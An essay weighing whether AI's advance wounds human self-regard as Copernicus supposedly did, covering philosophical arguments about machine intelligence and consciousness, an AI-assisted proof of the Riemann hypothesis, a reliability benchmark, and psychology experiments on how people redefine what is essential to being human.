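The historians Brague and Danielson have probably overcorrected. *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism* (2023) criticizes them, arguing that medieval thinkers could believe both that the Earth was filthy and that humanity was glorious. Danielson quotes the Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who died in 1494, on the "excremental and filthy parts of the lower world". But in the same work Pico calls man the most fortunate of beings, and has God say that he put man at the center so that man could see everything more easily. The Roman philosopher Seneca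 also thought the center offered a good view. But Brague notes, in an extract reproduced in *Quote of the Day* (2012), that of the classical texts the historian Hans Blumenberg quotes, only Seneca's describes the center as a privilege.

The medieval Jewish philosopher Saadia Gaon went further and argued from the Earth's position. He reasoned that the heavens surround the Earth on all sides, so the purpose of creation must be on the Earth. Since soil and water are lifeless and beasts are irrational, he concluded that this purpose must be man. Brague and Danielson knew about Gaon but treated him as an exception. Their critic adds Pico and Thomas Aquinas, who thought that God had made the heavenly bodies for the sake of man. Pico is a good example, but Aquinas is a weaker one because he inferred humanity's importance from the rational soul, not from where humans live.

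Stoffel thinks that both sides have paid too much attention to position and too little to movement. In the geocentric universe, the Earth was at the bottom, but it was at rest, and the heavens turned around it and supplied its needs. Many geocentrists took this privilege as a sign that the universe existed for humans. The seventeenth-century writer Cyrano de Bergerac mocked them by saying that nobody roasts a lark by turning the fireplace around it. Copernicus did take that privilege away.

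Stoffel also accepts that some people in later generations felt humiliated. By the second half of the seventeenth century, many people had grown up with the Sun at the center and thought of the center as the place of honor. They assumed that their ancestors had thought so too and had been proud to live there. Stoffel calls this assumption an anachronism. In 1686 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle had a character declare himself "extremely pleased" with Copernicus for humbling human vanity. Singham suspects that religious opponents had also spread the idea of a demotion to turn ordinary believers against the new astronomy.

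Some of the religious worries that Singham takes from the historian Thomas Kuhn concerned human uniqueness more than the Earth's position. If the Earth was just another planet, a good God might have put people on the other planets too. Those people could hardly be descended from Adam, and it was hard to see how they would hear of Christ. The threat from AI is closer to this worry than to the Earth's loss of its central position, because in both cases humans may not be the only intelligent beings.

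### From pride of place to pride of intellect

Stoffel argues that people like the story of Copernicus demoting humanity, even though it seems to insult them, because it also flatters them. In its most optimistic version, the ancients owed their dignity to a position that somebody else had given them. The moderns lost that position but earned a better kind of dignity by having the courage and intelligence to see through appearances. Danielson makes the same observation in *Dennis R. Danielson on Copernicus and Scientific Superiority*, where he calls the supposed dethronement a trick that "actually enthrones us modern 'scientific' humans". People who tell the story usually exclude themselves from the humans who foolishly believed they were the center of everything.

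Neither of them was writing about AI here, but one can infer that if pride in intelligence made up for the earlier losses, AI threatens that pride. People who learned that they weren't at the center of the universe could say that they had worked it out for themselves, and people who learned that they were related to apes could say that no other ape had discovered this. Someone whom a machine regularly outreasons can't console themselves this way. AI would then do more than add an item to Freud's list, because it would also take away what had made the other items bearable.

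The inference is plausible, but the history is more complicated than Stoffel's optimistic version suggests. Aquinas already placed humans above the stars because of their rational souls, and Gaon ruled out the beasts because they lacked reason. Pride in intellect was therefore much older than Copernicus and can't simply have replaced pride in position. This makes the idea of a compensation less exact, though it also means that the pride AI could disturb is even older. Stoffel is also describing how writers told the story, which is poor evidence of what most people felt. He says others told it with nostalgia or resignation, and they can't have found the compensation very satisfying.

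People may again find consolation in pride, this time at having built the machine, as a teacher can be proud of a student who surpasses her. But few people build AI systems, so most would have to take pride in other people's work. They might, as people do with moon landings they took no part in. This would be harder if machines came to do most of the designing.

### Discovering a fact and building a machine

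People can take pride in building AI, but Copernicus built nothing. He described a motion that already existed, so anyone who believed the Earth stood still was already mistaken. By contrast, the belief that nothing on Earth reasons better than humans was presumably true in 1900. If machines make it false, they will have changed the facts rather than exposed an old mistake.

The comparison with Copernicus fits Bratton's main claim, that intelligence was never something only humans could have, because building a working machine also shows that such a machine was always possible. It does not fit claims about human supremacy or indispensability, which depend on which machines people build and what they allow those machines to do.

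People therefore have a choice about AI that they never had about astronomy. The Catholic Church turned against Copernicus's theory in 1616 and kept its ban until 1822, but the ban had no effect on the Earth's motion. A government that bans a machine may prevent it from existing. It is good to accept a discovery about the solar system gracefully, but accepting a technology in the same way can become an excuse for not making decisions about it.

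Planets also don't compete with people for work. A farmer who became a Copernican in 1650 changed his beliefs but kept doing the same work for the same price. An AI system can take over a person's work, and that person may lose their income even if they have no opinion about the nature of intelligence. This is the most serious difference, because it removes the comfort that people often take from the comparison. Humanity recovered from Copernicus, but it had only lost a belief. That recovery is not evidence about whether people would do as well after losing their usefulness, or about replacement or extinction, so the comparison can at most support the claim that AI demotes human intelligence.

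Finally, the Copernican change took generations. Copernicus published his book in 1543, and Newton's theory of motion and gravity, which settled the scientific case, followed in 1687. *Galileo was sneak* (2013), however, quotes Danielson as saying that the last scientific obstacles remained until the nineteenth century. Hardly anyone had to replace the old picture of the universe with the new one within a single career. People who meet AI mid-career have much less time to adjust.

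The speed of the change has no bearing on whether machines are intelligent, but it makes the adjustment harder and affects the claim about trauma. Singham dates the idea of a Copernican demotion to about 1650, a century after Copernicus's book, when scientists had already accepted the theory. Bratton announced the AI trauma while it was still "in the making". He may be right, but he can't cite Copernicus as a precedent for a trauma that people felt as it happened.

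### The Copernican principle

In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the rule that people should assume they do not occupy a special position in the universe unless they have evidence that they do. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Copernicus himself would not have agreed with it, because he put the Sun at the center and, as Stoffel notes, believed that the world had been created for man.

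Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, apply the principle to consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. They call beings "behaviorally sophisticated" if they can pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate, whether or not they feel anything. They assume that such beings evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies, which is a very low estimate. If humans were the only conscious ones, they would be inexplicably lucky, as if they lived at the exact center of the universe. They conclude that people should presume a behaviorally sophisticated alien is conscious.

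Without some restrictions, the principle would imply far too much. Any five playing cards are an improbable hand, but only a few hands, such as a royal flush, are striking enough to need an explanation. Schwitzgebel and Pober think consciousness is striking in this way and having ten fingers is not. The comparison group matters too. Humans are very special among things that contain carbon, but that group includes lumps of coal, which people already have good reason to think aren't conscious. The principle applies only where such evidence is missing. Even then, it implies only that humans are not extremely unusual. If a tenth of the sophisticated species were conscious, humans would need just a little luck to be among them. To support a presumption that every such species is conscious, Schwitzgebel and Pober add that a difference in consciousness should come with some other important difference.

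Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that the same reasoning often doesn't apply to robots. A viceroy butterfly looks like a monarch because predators avoid monarchs, which are toxic, so its wings are poor evidence that it is toxic. Similarly, a person who says "hello" normally intends to greet somebody, but a toy says it because its designers knew how children would react. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn first by matching human text. Different text would have led them to give different answers, even if the world had been the same. When a chatbot says that Sacramento is the capital of California, its answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a person's would be.

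An alien and a robot could thus behave the same way and deserve different presumptions about consciousness because they came about differently. Here, the fact that people built AI matters as evidence. The argument shows only that humanlike conversation can't establish that a machine is conscious; a mimic may still be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that models are less purely mimics now that developers reward them for correct answers and successful actions, and that the argument would not apply to a system that learned mainly by interacting directly with the world.

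Pober and Schwitzgebel's *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues that sophisticated aliens probably differ from humans in their basic chemistry, and that it would be un-Copernican to suppose that only human chemistry supports consciousness. The two disagree about what this means for computer chips. Pober would assume that a material cannot support consciousness until there is some reason to think it can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once human chemistry has lost its special status, there is no good reason to exclude silicon in advance, provided that it can support sufficiently sophisticated behavior. The Copernican principle does not settle their disagreement, so it is not enough on its own to show that machines have minds like those of humans.

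It can't show that machines are intelligent either, although the objection from mimicry is often much weaker there. A gopher snake that shakes its tail like a rattlesnake still has no venom, but a program that imitates a strong chess player well enough to beat everybody is a strong chess player, whether or not it feels anything. Schwitzgebel and Pober are willing to grant that AI may match or surpass humans in sophisticated behavior overall. Whether such behavior amounts to intelligence depends on what people meant by the word.

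## Whether machines now have what people meant by intelligence

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) discussed what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that it would be dreadful if machines could think, so we should hope that they can't. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer that superiority to be necessary, because then humans could never lose their commanding position. He expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly, since they value the power of thinking more than other people do. He did not think the objection deserved a refutation, and instead recommended consolation, which he suggested looking for in the transmigration of souls.

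Turing was joking, but he had a fair point that wanting something to be true is not evidence that it is. Unlike Freud and Bratton, he did not treat his critics' motive as a reason to think they were wrong, and he answered eight other objections on their merits.

Turing was less helpful about what "thinking" means. He wrote that if the meaning depends on how people commonly use the word, something like a Gallup poll would have to settle whether machines can think, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with the conversation game that became the Turing test, which suited him because he wanted to know what machines could do. Anyone who says that AI has taken a belief away from people can't drop the ordinary meaning so easily, because people held the belief in ordinary words. They also held more than one belief, and machines may have disproved that human intelligence is unique without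 disproving that it is supreme or that it is the standard.

### Whether humans are the only ones

In a loose sense of the word, some other animals were known to be intelligent before anyone built a chatbot. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) reviews evidence from both animals and AI, and concludes that it is "increasingly difficult to consider humans uniquely intelligent". But few people are upset to hear that a crow can solve a puzzle. They thought humans were unique in having general intelligence, the ability to apply one's mind to almost anything.

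In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues, a group of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, argued that machines now have general intelligence. They used a common definition of the term, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their main argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is about fairness. People judge whether others understand something from accumulated evidence in conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues argue that the same evidence should count for machines.

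They sorted that evidence into three tiers. In Johnson's summary for the University of California, the first tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had already met the first two, and that general intelligence does not require the third. They too ended by invoking Copernicus and Darwin, and wrote that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

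Some readers of the philosophy site were not convinced. Daniel Story noticed that the definition measures machines by what humans can do, yet when critics point out that many human tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues dismiss this as an anthropocentric bias. He is right that this is inconsistent. They could fix it by excluding bodily tasks from the definition, but their claim would then be narrower. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require the ability to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it answered every question accurately, even though it spoke only when consulted. Conner wanted more argument than that, and the example does depend on the reader already agreeing that such an oracle would be intelligent.

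*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply in Gary Marcus's newsletter, says that good test scores are not enough because AI still lacks flexibility, generality and reliability. It also cites AI's modest effects on productivity, but these are weak evidence about intelligence, since companies can also be slow to make use of a clever employee. The reliability objection is more serious, and researchers can test it.

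### Four objections, and what more capability could do to them

Some critics would not give way however well the machines performed, so it is worth asking of each what could change their mind.

Hubert Dreyfus would have had to concede some points. Grabiner recounts that Dreyfus argued, in a 1965 paper called "Alchemy and AI" and a later book, that AI researchers wrongly assumed the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information. In his view, people can tell what is essential in a situation because they live in the world as beings with bodies and concerns. He compared trying to achieve this with a computer to trying to reach the moon by climbing trees. He gleefully listed what researchers had predicted in 1960 that a computer would do within ten years: become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and translate between languages.

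Computers have now done all three. Dreyfus had said they failed because success was impossible, so their success counts against him. It counts less against his criticism of rules, because the systems that learned to translate well were neural networks rather than the rule-following programs he attacked. His claim about the body is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues replied that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and they cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Conner answered that Hawking had a body all his life. He also thought the objection was stronger when made about feedback, since an intelligent being has to adapt to how its surroundings respond. A machine can receive feedback without arms and legs, so more capable machines could answer this version as well.

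In his best-known argument, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook for matching one character with another. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rulebook to produce answers that a fluent speaker might give. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, so Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese even if the man does not. Better AI could not settle this dispute, because Searle already assumes that the machine performs perfectly.

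The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related argument in the discussion at Daily Nous. In principle, somebody could build a table listing a good reply to everything a person might type. The table would pass any written test, but only the people who compiled it would be intelligent. When another reader asked whether output alone, however good, could persuade him that a machine was intelligent, Maudlin said no. He thinks people credit each other with intelligence partly because they know other people have brains like theirs. He considers an AI system's resemblance to people weaker evidence of intelligence, because engineers built the system to resemble them. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue similarly about consciousness.

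Maudlin is right that behavior does not guarantee intelligence. But he also says that the inference should take account of all the evidence, and some of that evidence favors the machines. A table can only contain answers that somebody has already worked out. If a system solves a problem that nobody had solved, its makers cannot have put the solution in, so the system must have worked out at least some of it. The table is then no longer a good comparison, though it is still open whether the way the system found the solution counts as intelligence.

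Luciano Floridi, who compared AI with a toaster in 2014, has since described it as agency without intelligence. He means that engineers have built systems that can act successfully without being intelligent. Greater capability can't refute this view, because each new success counts as more agency. But if a machine can prove a deep theorem without intelligence, then proving deep theorems doesn't take intelligence, which hardly anyone used to believe. Floridi can keep intelligence unique to humans only by excluding much of what people used to admire about it.

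In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that a system trained on human writing reflects human intelligence without having any, just as the face in a bathroom mirror is not a second face. Evidence can partly test this objection. A mirror can show only what is in front of it, so the comparison fits less well the more a system produces that no human had thought of. Vallor also worries that systems trained on the past will keep people repeating it, a danger that could grow as the systems improve.

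### Intelligence and consciousness

Several of these critics are partly talking about consciousness. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* defines intelligence as "an inner state that makes discernment possible", which includes an impulse to produce doubt and resolve it. This could describe behavior that researchers can check for, in which a system detects conflicting evidence, looks for more and changes its answer. It could also describe what doubt feels like, in which case no test of performance is enough.

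People probably meant both ability and consciousness. Until recently, everyone who could argue a legal case or explain a proof was also conscious, so nobody needed to decide which of the two made them intelligent. Now that machines can do these things, people have to decide, and the ordinary use of the word doesn't settle the question. If intelligence includes consciousness, humans may still be the only ones with general intelligence, and Searle's argument is a reason to think so. But his argument doesn't apply if intelligence means the capacity to solve problems and reach goals in many areas.

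Machines need to be intelligent only in the second sense to demote human intelligence. Whether a machine feels anything may matter a great deal for how people should treat it, but not for whether it outperforms them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The third tier, for revolutionary breakthroughs, is relevant to supremacy. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing where these zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

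Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with excellent records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis, by the end of the year. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. Claude's own estimate, when somebody asked, was a 0.05% chance of a proof in the following 40 days.

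Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, instead of an ordinary paper. Within a day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library had certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that they had to establish four things. First, the library had to state the hypothesis correctly, and experts in number theory had already vetted that statement. Second, the code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. Third, the code had to prove that exact statement, and two independent tools compared what it proved with the library's version. Fourth, the reasoning had to be valid, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a mathematical proof that they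 cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Claude did not do all this alone. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had been working toward combining two quite different ideas, one of them new, that had already worked together in a simplified "toy" version of the problem. He then found the setting in the real problem that corresponded to the toy one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers six weeks and starts with a result that OpenAI, a rival company, announced on October 6.

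How much credit belongs to Claude depends partly on how much work was left once Alpöge had set the direction. Grabiner raised the same question in 1986 about BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered scientific laws from data. Its makers claimed that the programs started from the same point as the original scientists. Given a table of each planet's distance from the sun and the time it takes to go around, BACON found Kepler's third law, which relates the two. But Kepler had to calculate those numbers from the planets' observed positions, using Copernicus's controversial theory. BACON also rediscovered Joseph Black's law for the temperature of mixtures from figures for mass and temperature, but before Black, nobody had clearly distinguished temperature from heat. Grabiner concluded that once someone has chosen the right data, the work of discovery is essentially over.

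In the Riemann case, much of the work remained after Alpöge chose the direction. The argument needed far more mathematics than he had imagined, and he describes watching much of it in awe. It is fair to say that he supplied the strategy and some of the decisive ideas, while the machine supplied other decisive ideas and most of the execution. This is very strong evidence against the claim that human intelligence is unique, at least if intelligence means problem-solving. The evidence against human supremacy is more limited. The case shows that a mathematician with a machine can do what no mathematician had managed in 167 years, and that the machine was better than an expert at part of the work, but it does not show what the machine would have done without Alpöge.

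The proof also unsettled how mathematicians judge each other's work. They used to accept a proof after other mathematicians had read and understood it. This time, computers certified the proof before anyone could explain it properly, so human understanding was not the test of its correctness. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* as a guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. The draft of November 22 runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright. Humans still chose the problem and wrote down what would count as solving it.

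Williams warns that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI systems might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Giving them easy questions is a good way to investigate this.

### An exam that people find easy

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did so with 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote original questions and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries, and that at least three out of four people solved using only pen and paper. They then added three close variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout, which gave them 136 groups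 of four.

The best five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes sixteen correct answers. Because small error rates add up over sixteen answers, the same five models averaged about 86% on that measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual errors, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects that partly hid one another, caused nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models struggled with the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

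This supports the complaint that AI is unreliable, but it doesn't show that humans are more reliable. The people who answered the original questions, once each, got 90.8% of them right, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. The selection of questions had favored the humans, since the researchers threw out ones that people found hard and kept ones that models had failed. Nobody asked the people to answer each question sixteen times. Someone with their error rate who made mistakes purely at random would get all sixteen answers right only about one time in five. Real people would probably do better, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions, but the exam doesn't measure how much better.

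It does show that different things are hard for people and machines. In the larger set of draft questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and rule-following, and the models did the reverse. Logical deduction was hardest for people, but the models almost always got it right. People also made a kind of mistake they often criticize in chatbots. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

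If one student beats another in every subject, they are easy to compare. If each is better at some subjects, the comparison depends on how much each subject matters, and there may be no correct answer. The same is now true of comparing humans with machines. People used to believe that humans were the best at every kind of hard thinking, but machines are now better at some kinds. Strictly, one could still say that nothing is more intelligent than humans, because no system yet surpasses them at everything. That remaining advantage may not last, either. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the top-ranked model, scored 83.4% on the test of consistency, nine points below its successor.

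### Moving the goalposts

People who defend AI often complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics decide that the test never measured intelligence. The complaint has some basis. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recalls that people dismissed early language models as "autocomplete on steroids", and later models now do work that would have astonished the same people. Dreyfus listed proving an important theorem among the things computers could not do, and some critics will now say that theorems are just symbols. The Riemann hypothesis is an awkward case for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, points out that people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI, so nobody can say that AI companies picked it afterwards because it suited machines.

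But people must be able to change a test of intelligence, because a test is only evidence and may turn out to be bad evidence. Some people said in the 1960s that Weizenbaum's ELIZA had passed the Turing test. If nobody had been willing to revise the test, machines would have counted as intelligent since 1966. Similarly, it was once reasonable to think that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be good at much else. IBM's Deep Blue showed that this was false in 1997, when it beat the champion largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. It would have been foolish to keep using chess as a test of general intelligence after that.

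A change of this kind is legitimate if the critic can say what was wrong with the old test, apart from the fact that a machine passed it, and is willing to apply the new test to people. A demand for reliability meets the first condition, since everyone wants a pharmacist to be right every time, but meeting the second requires measuring how reliable people are. Demands for bodily experience, or for learning from as few examples as a child does, should meet the same two conditions. Chen and colleagues answer the demand about learning by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays no worse than one who took a single year. They are right about how well someone plays now, but the slow learner is at a disadvantage if the test is how quickly someone could pick up a game that nobody has played before.

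Enthusiasts also change the criteria for intelligence, usually by making them easier to meet. BACON's makers credited the program with scientific discovery for finding a formula in numbers that somebody else had selected. Chen and colleagues set aside bodily skills, although their own definition seemed to include them.

Both sides mostly still measure machines against people. The definition in Nature is about what a human can do, and Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, setting aside the view that nothing has it. So the human standard has survived better than the belief that human intelligence is unique, even among people who write that Turing's machines have arrived. The standard is weakest in fields like mathematics, where there is another way to check an answer, and strongest in conversation, art and practical judgment, where people often decide what counts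 as good.

This helps explain why the argument keeps coming back to people. In 1961, the British philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that the mind is not a machine. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human standing outside the system can see that the statement is true, so humans can do something the machine cannot. Grabiner reports that some critics accused Lucas of thinking too highly of humans, who can't always recognize such a truth either. One suggested that if formal systems cannot fully know themselves, perhaps people can't either. Lucas and these critics agreed on what Gödel had proved about formal systems but disagreed about whether people share the same limits.

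The dispute over AI's false statements has the same form. Chen and colleagues say these mistakes don't rule out general intelligence, because people also confidently assert false memories. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that an expert can usually say which parts of an answer are shaky, while nobody can predict where a language model will go wrong. Researchers could test the claim about experts by studying only people.

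## How people respond when machines match or beat them

Freud inferred humanity's wounded self-love from infants and patients, and Bratton inferred a trauma from how heatedly people argue about AI. Psychologists have looked for a reaction more directly, by telling some people about capable machines and others about something else, then comparing what the two groups say about human beings.

### What people consider essential to being human

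When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, began to wonder whether people would change their idea of what makes someone human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes Santoro as saying that people who discussed such victories "often seemed defensive" and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do.

The researchers drew up a list of 20 attributes. Ten were things machines could also do to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humor and feeling love. In a preliminary survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the others. In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial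 Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

In four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, Santoro and Monin (2023) found that people rated traits such as love and humor as more essential to being human when they learned of advances in AI. They call this the AI Effect. In one experiment, merely mentioning that AI was advancing produced it. Participants rated logic as highly as before, though Santoro and Monin had expected them to value logic and language less as machines improved at both.

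The result fits the theory that people defend themselves against a threat, but people might also answer this way without feeling threatened. A woman standing among short friends may mention her height when describing herself because it sets her apart. Likewise, someone who has just read about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean "what sets people apart from machines", which makes love a better answer than arithmetic. The ratings measure what people consider important, not whether they are upset. The participants also read about AI shortly before ChatGPT made it familiar, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use such tools every day would still react.

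Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, reported nearly the opposite pattern from three experiments with 920 people in China. They studied agency, the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communicating. In the first experiment, which had 240 participants, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 in the group that read about impressive robots, 5.20 in the group that read about primitive ones and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. The two reading groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually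 consider a medium-sized effect.

A second experiment, with 350 people, produced a similar gap and tested a possible reason for it. Participants who read about the impressive robots agreed much more strongly, by 0.84 standard deviations, that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring. Xu and colleagues call this feeling distinctiveness threat, but in their statistical model it accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in agency ratings. In the third experiment, they tried to change the feeling directly by telling half of 330 people that robots' behavior showed humanlike agency and the other half that it did not. Agency ratings differed only slightly, 4.63 against 4.84. Ratings of the capacity to feel stayed above 6 in every group.

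So the American participants thought more highly of the abilities that machines lack, while the Chinese participants thought less highly of the ones that machines share. Neither group changed its opinion of the remaining abilities. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies covered abilities that people have long shared with machines, such as computation, whose importance had little room to fall. Those studies also compared people who were thinking about AI with people who weren't, whereas both groups of readers in Xu and colleagues' experiments were thinking about robots.

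The wording of the question may explain more. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an ability was to being human, but Xu and colleagues asked whether it was more essential for humans or for robots. Somebody who learns that ChatGPT can plan might move toward the robot end of that scale because planning now seems essential to a robot, without seeming any less essential to humans. Even the people who had read about remarkable robots rated these abilities as more essential for humans on average, on the human side of the scale's midpoint of 4. A shift of half a point after reading a short text is evidence that people adjust their view of humanity when they compare it with machines, but it is far too small to call a trauma.

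### Robots that look like people

Older research measured something closer to fear. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016), Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten showed 182 Italians photographs of one of three kinds of robot. Some saw mechanical robots, such as a machine on wheels. Others saw humanoids, which have a human shape but are obviously machines, or androids, which copy the human body closely enough to pass for a person. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements, including that the robot seemed "to lessen the value of human existence" and that it would soon control humans.

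Androids worried people most, averaging 3.23 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strong agreement, compared with 2.62 for humanoids and 2.19 for mechanical robots. All three averages are below 4, so the typical participant disagreed, at least mildly, that even an android would do such damage. In a second study, 51 psychology students, nearly all women, saw all three kinds of robot and rated androids at 4.16, just above neutral. They also said that androids blurred the line between humans and machines the most, which partly accounted for the higher scores. Other researchers later replicated the link between human appearance, a blurred line and fear of damage.

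These studies support the idea of a Copernican trauma less than they may seem to, because they varied how the robots looked. Participants in the first study credited androids with somewhat more of a mind, but the androids' human appearance, not this difference, explained why participants found them more worrying. ChatGPT and AlphaGo do not look human, so the findings may not apply to them. The four statements also combine different fears. Someone may think robots will take control without worrying about the value of human existence, although Ferrari and colleagues found that people who had one fear usually had the others.

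The theory behind these studies is that people want their own group to be distinct and will defend it against a group that comes too close. That alone would predict that a more humanlike machine makes people value human beings more. *AI-induced dehumanization*, a series of studies of how AI affects the treatment of workers, found that it can make people value them less. When a machine displayed social and emotional abilities, participants credited it with something like a human mind. They still judged it lower than real people, but their judgment of real people then fell toward their judgment of the machine. The paper links this drop to several kinds of mistreatment.

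According to a summary by the London School of Economics, people who had watched robots do things like dancing were more willing to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing workers in capsule dormitories. People who had encountered an emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for treating employees badly. But when the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, participants saw people as more human.

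In the last result, a machine plainly beyond human ability raised people's regard for one another, and the harm came from machines that seemed a little like people. This matters for Bratton's argument because he expects the trauma to come from finding that human intelligence is not special. The participants who accepted capsule dormitories showed no sign of wounded pride and were not defending humanity.

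### Wounded pride and other worries

People can dislike AI for many reasons unrelated to self-love, and opinion surveys often don't separate these reasons. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2012 European survey in which 70% of respondents had a positive attitude to robots, but more than 60% thought it inappropriate to use them to look after children, the elderly or disabled people. The second figure could come equally from pride in human care or from parents' fear that a machine might injure their child.

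Open-ended questions may reveal more than fixed ones. In Japan, Kamide and colleagues showed 900 people videos of humanoids and androids in everyday settings and analyzed their unprompted comments. Many comments expressed fear that robots would threaten human relationships and identity, and many expressed fear that somebody would use robots for evil. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary people, not only philosophers, worry about human identity. It doesn't show how common the worry is or how much it troubles them, and reactions to lifelike androids may not carry over to programs that write essays.

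Similar distinctions apply at work. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* distinguishes between the threat to a person's professional identity, the threat to the meaning of their work and the fear of losing their job, any of which may follow from the belief that AI could replace them. A surgeon close to retirement might be sad that a machine operates better than she does without fearing for her income, while a younger colleague who doesn't mind the comparison might be terrified about his mortgage. A survey that asked only whether AI worries them would get the same answer from both.

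Some people have plainly felt the hurt that Freud described. In 2014, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that EMI, a program that wrote music in the style of famous composers, had terrified him. He also said that people would become relics if computers ever became smarter than them. He wasn't a professional composer, so he can't have been worrying about his job. His distress is a clear example of a narcissistic wound, though it is only a single case.

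An essay in UnHerd (2026) makes the much larger claim that AI, the search for aliens and attempts to lengthen human life are a series of "ontological shocks" that amount to a Second Copernican Revolution. According to the essay, most people do not acknowledge the shocks, "even if we all feel it", and numb themselves with dating advice and celebrity gossip. This is good testimony about how the present feels to one writer, but as a claim about everybody it cannot be proved wrong. It treats talk about AI as evidence of shock and talk about pop stars as evidence of numbing, although some people may simply like pop stars.

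### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have known for ten years that machines can beat them. Lee Sedol, a former world champion, lost to AlphaGo in March 2016. He said afterwards that the match had made him question human creativity, wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones, and realize that he "must study Go more". He retired in 2019 and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best human player, he would not be at the top, because there was now an opponent nobody could defeat.

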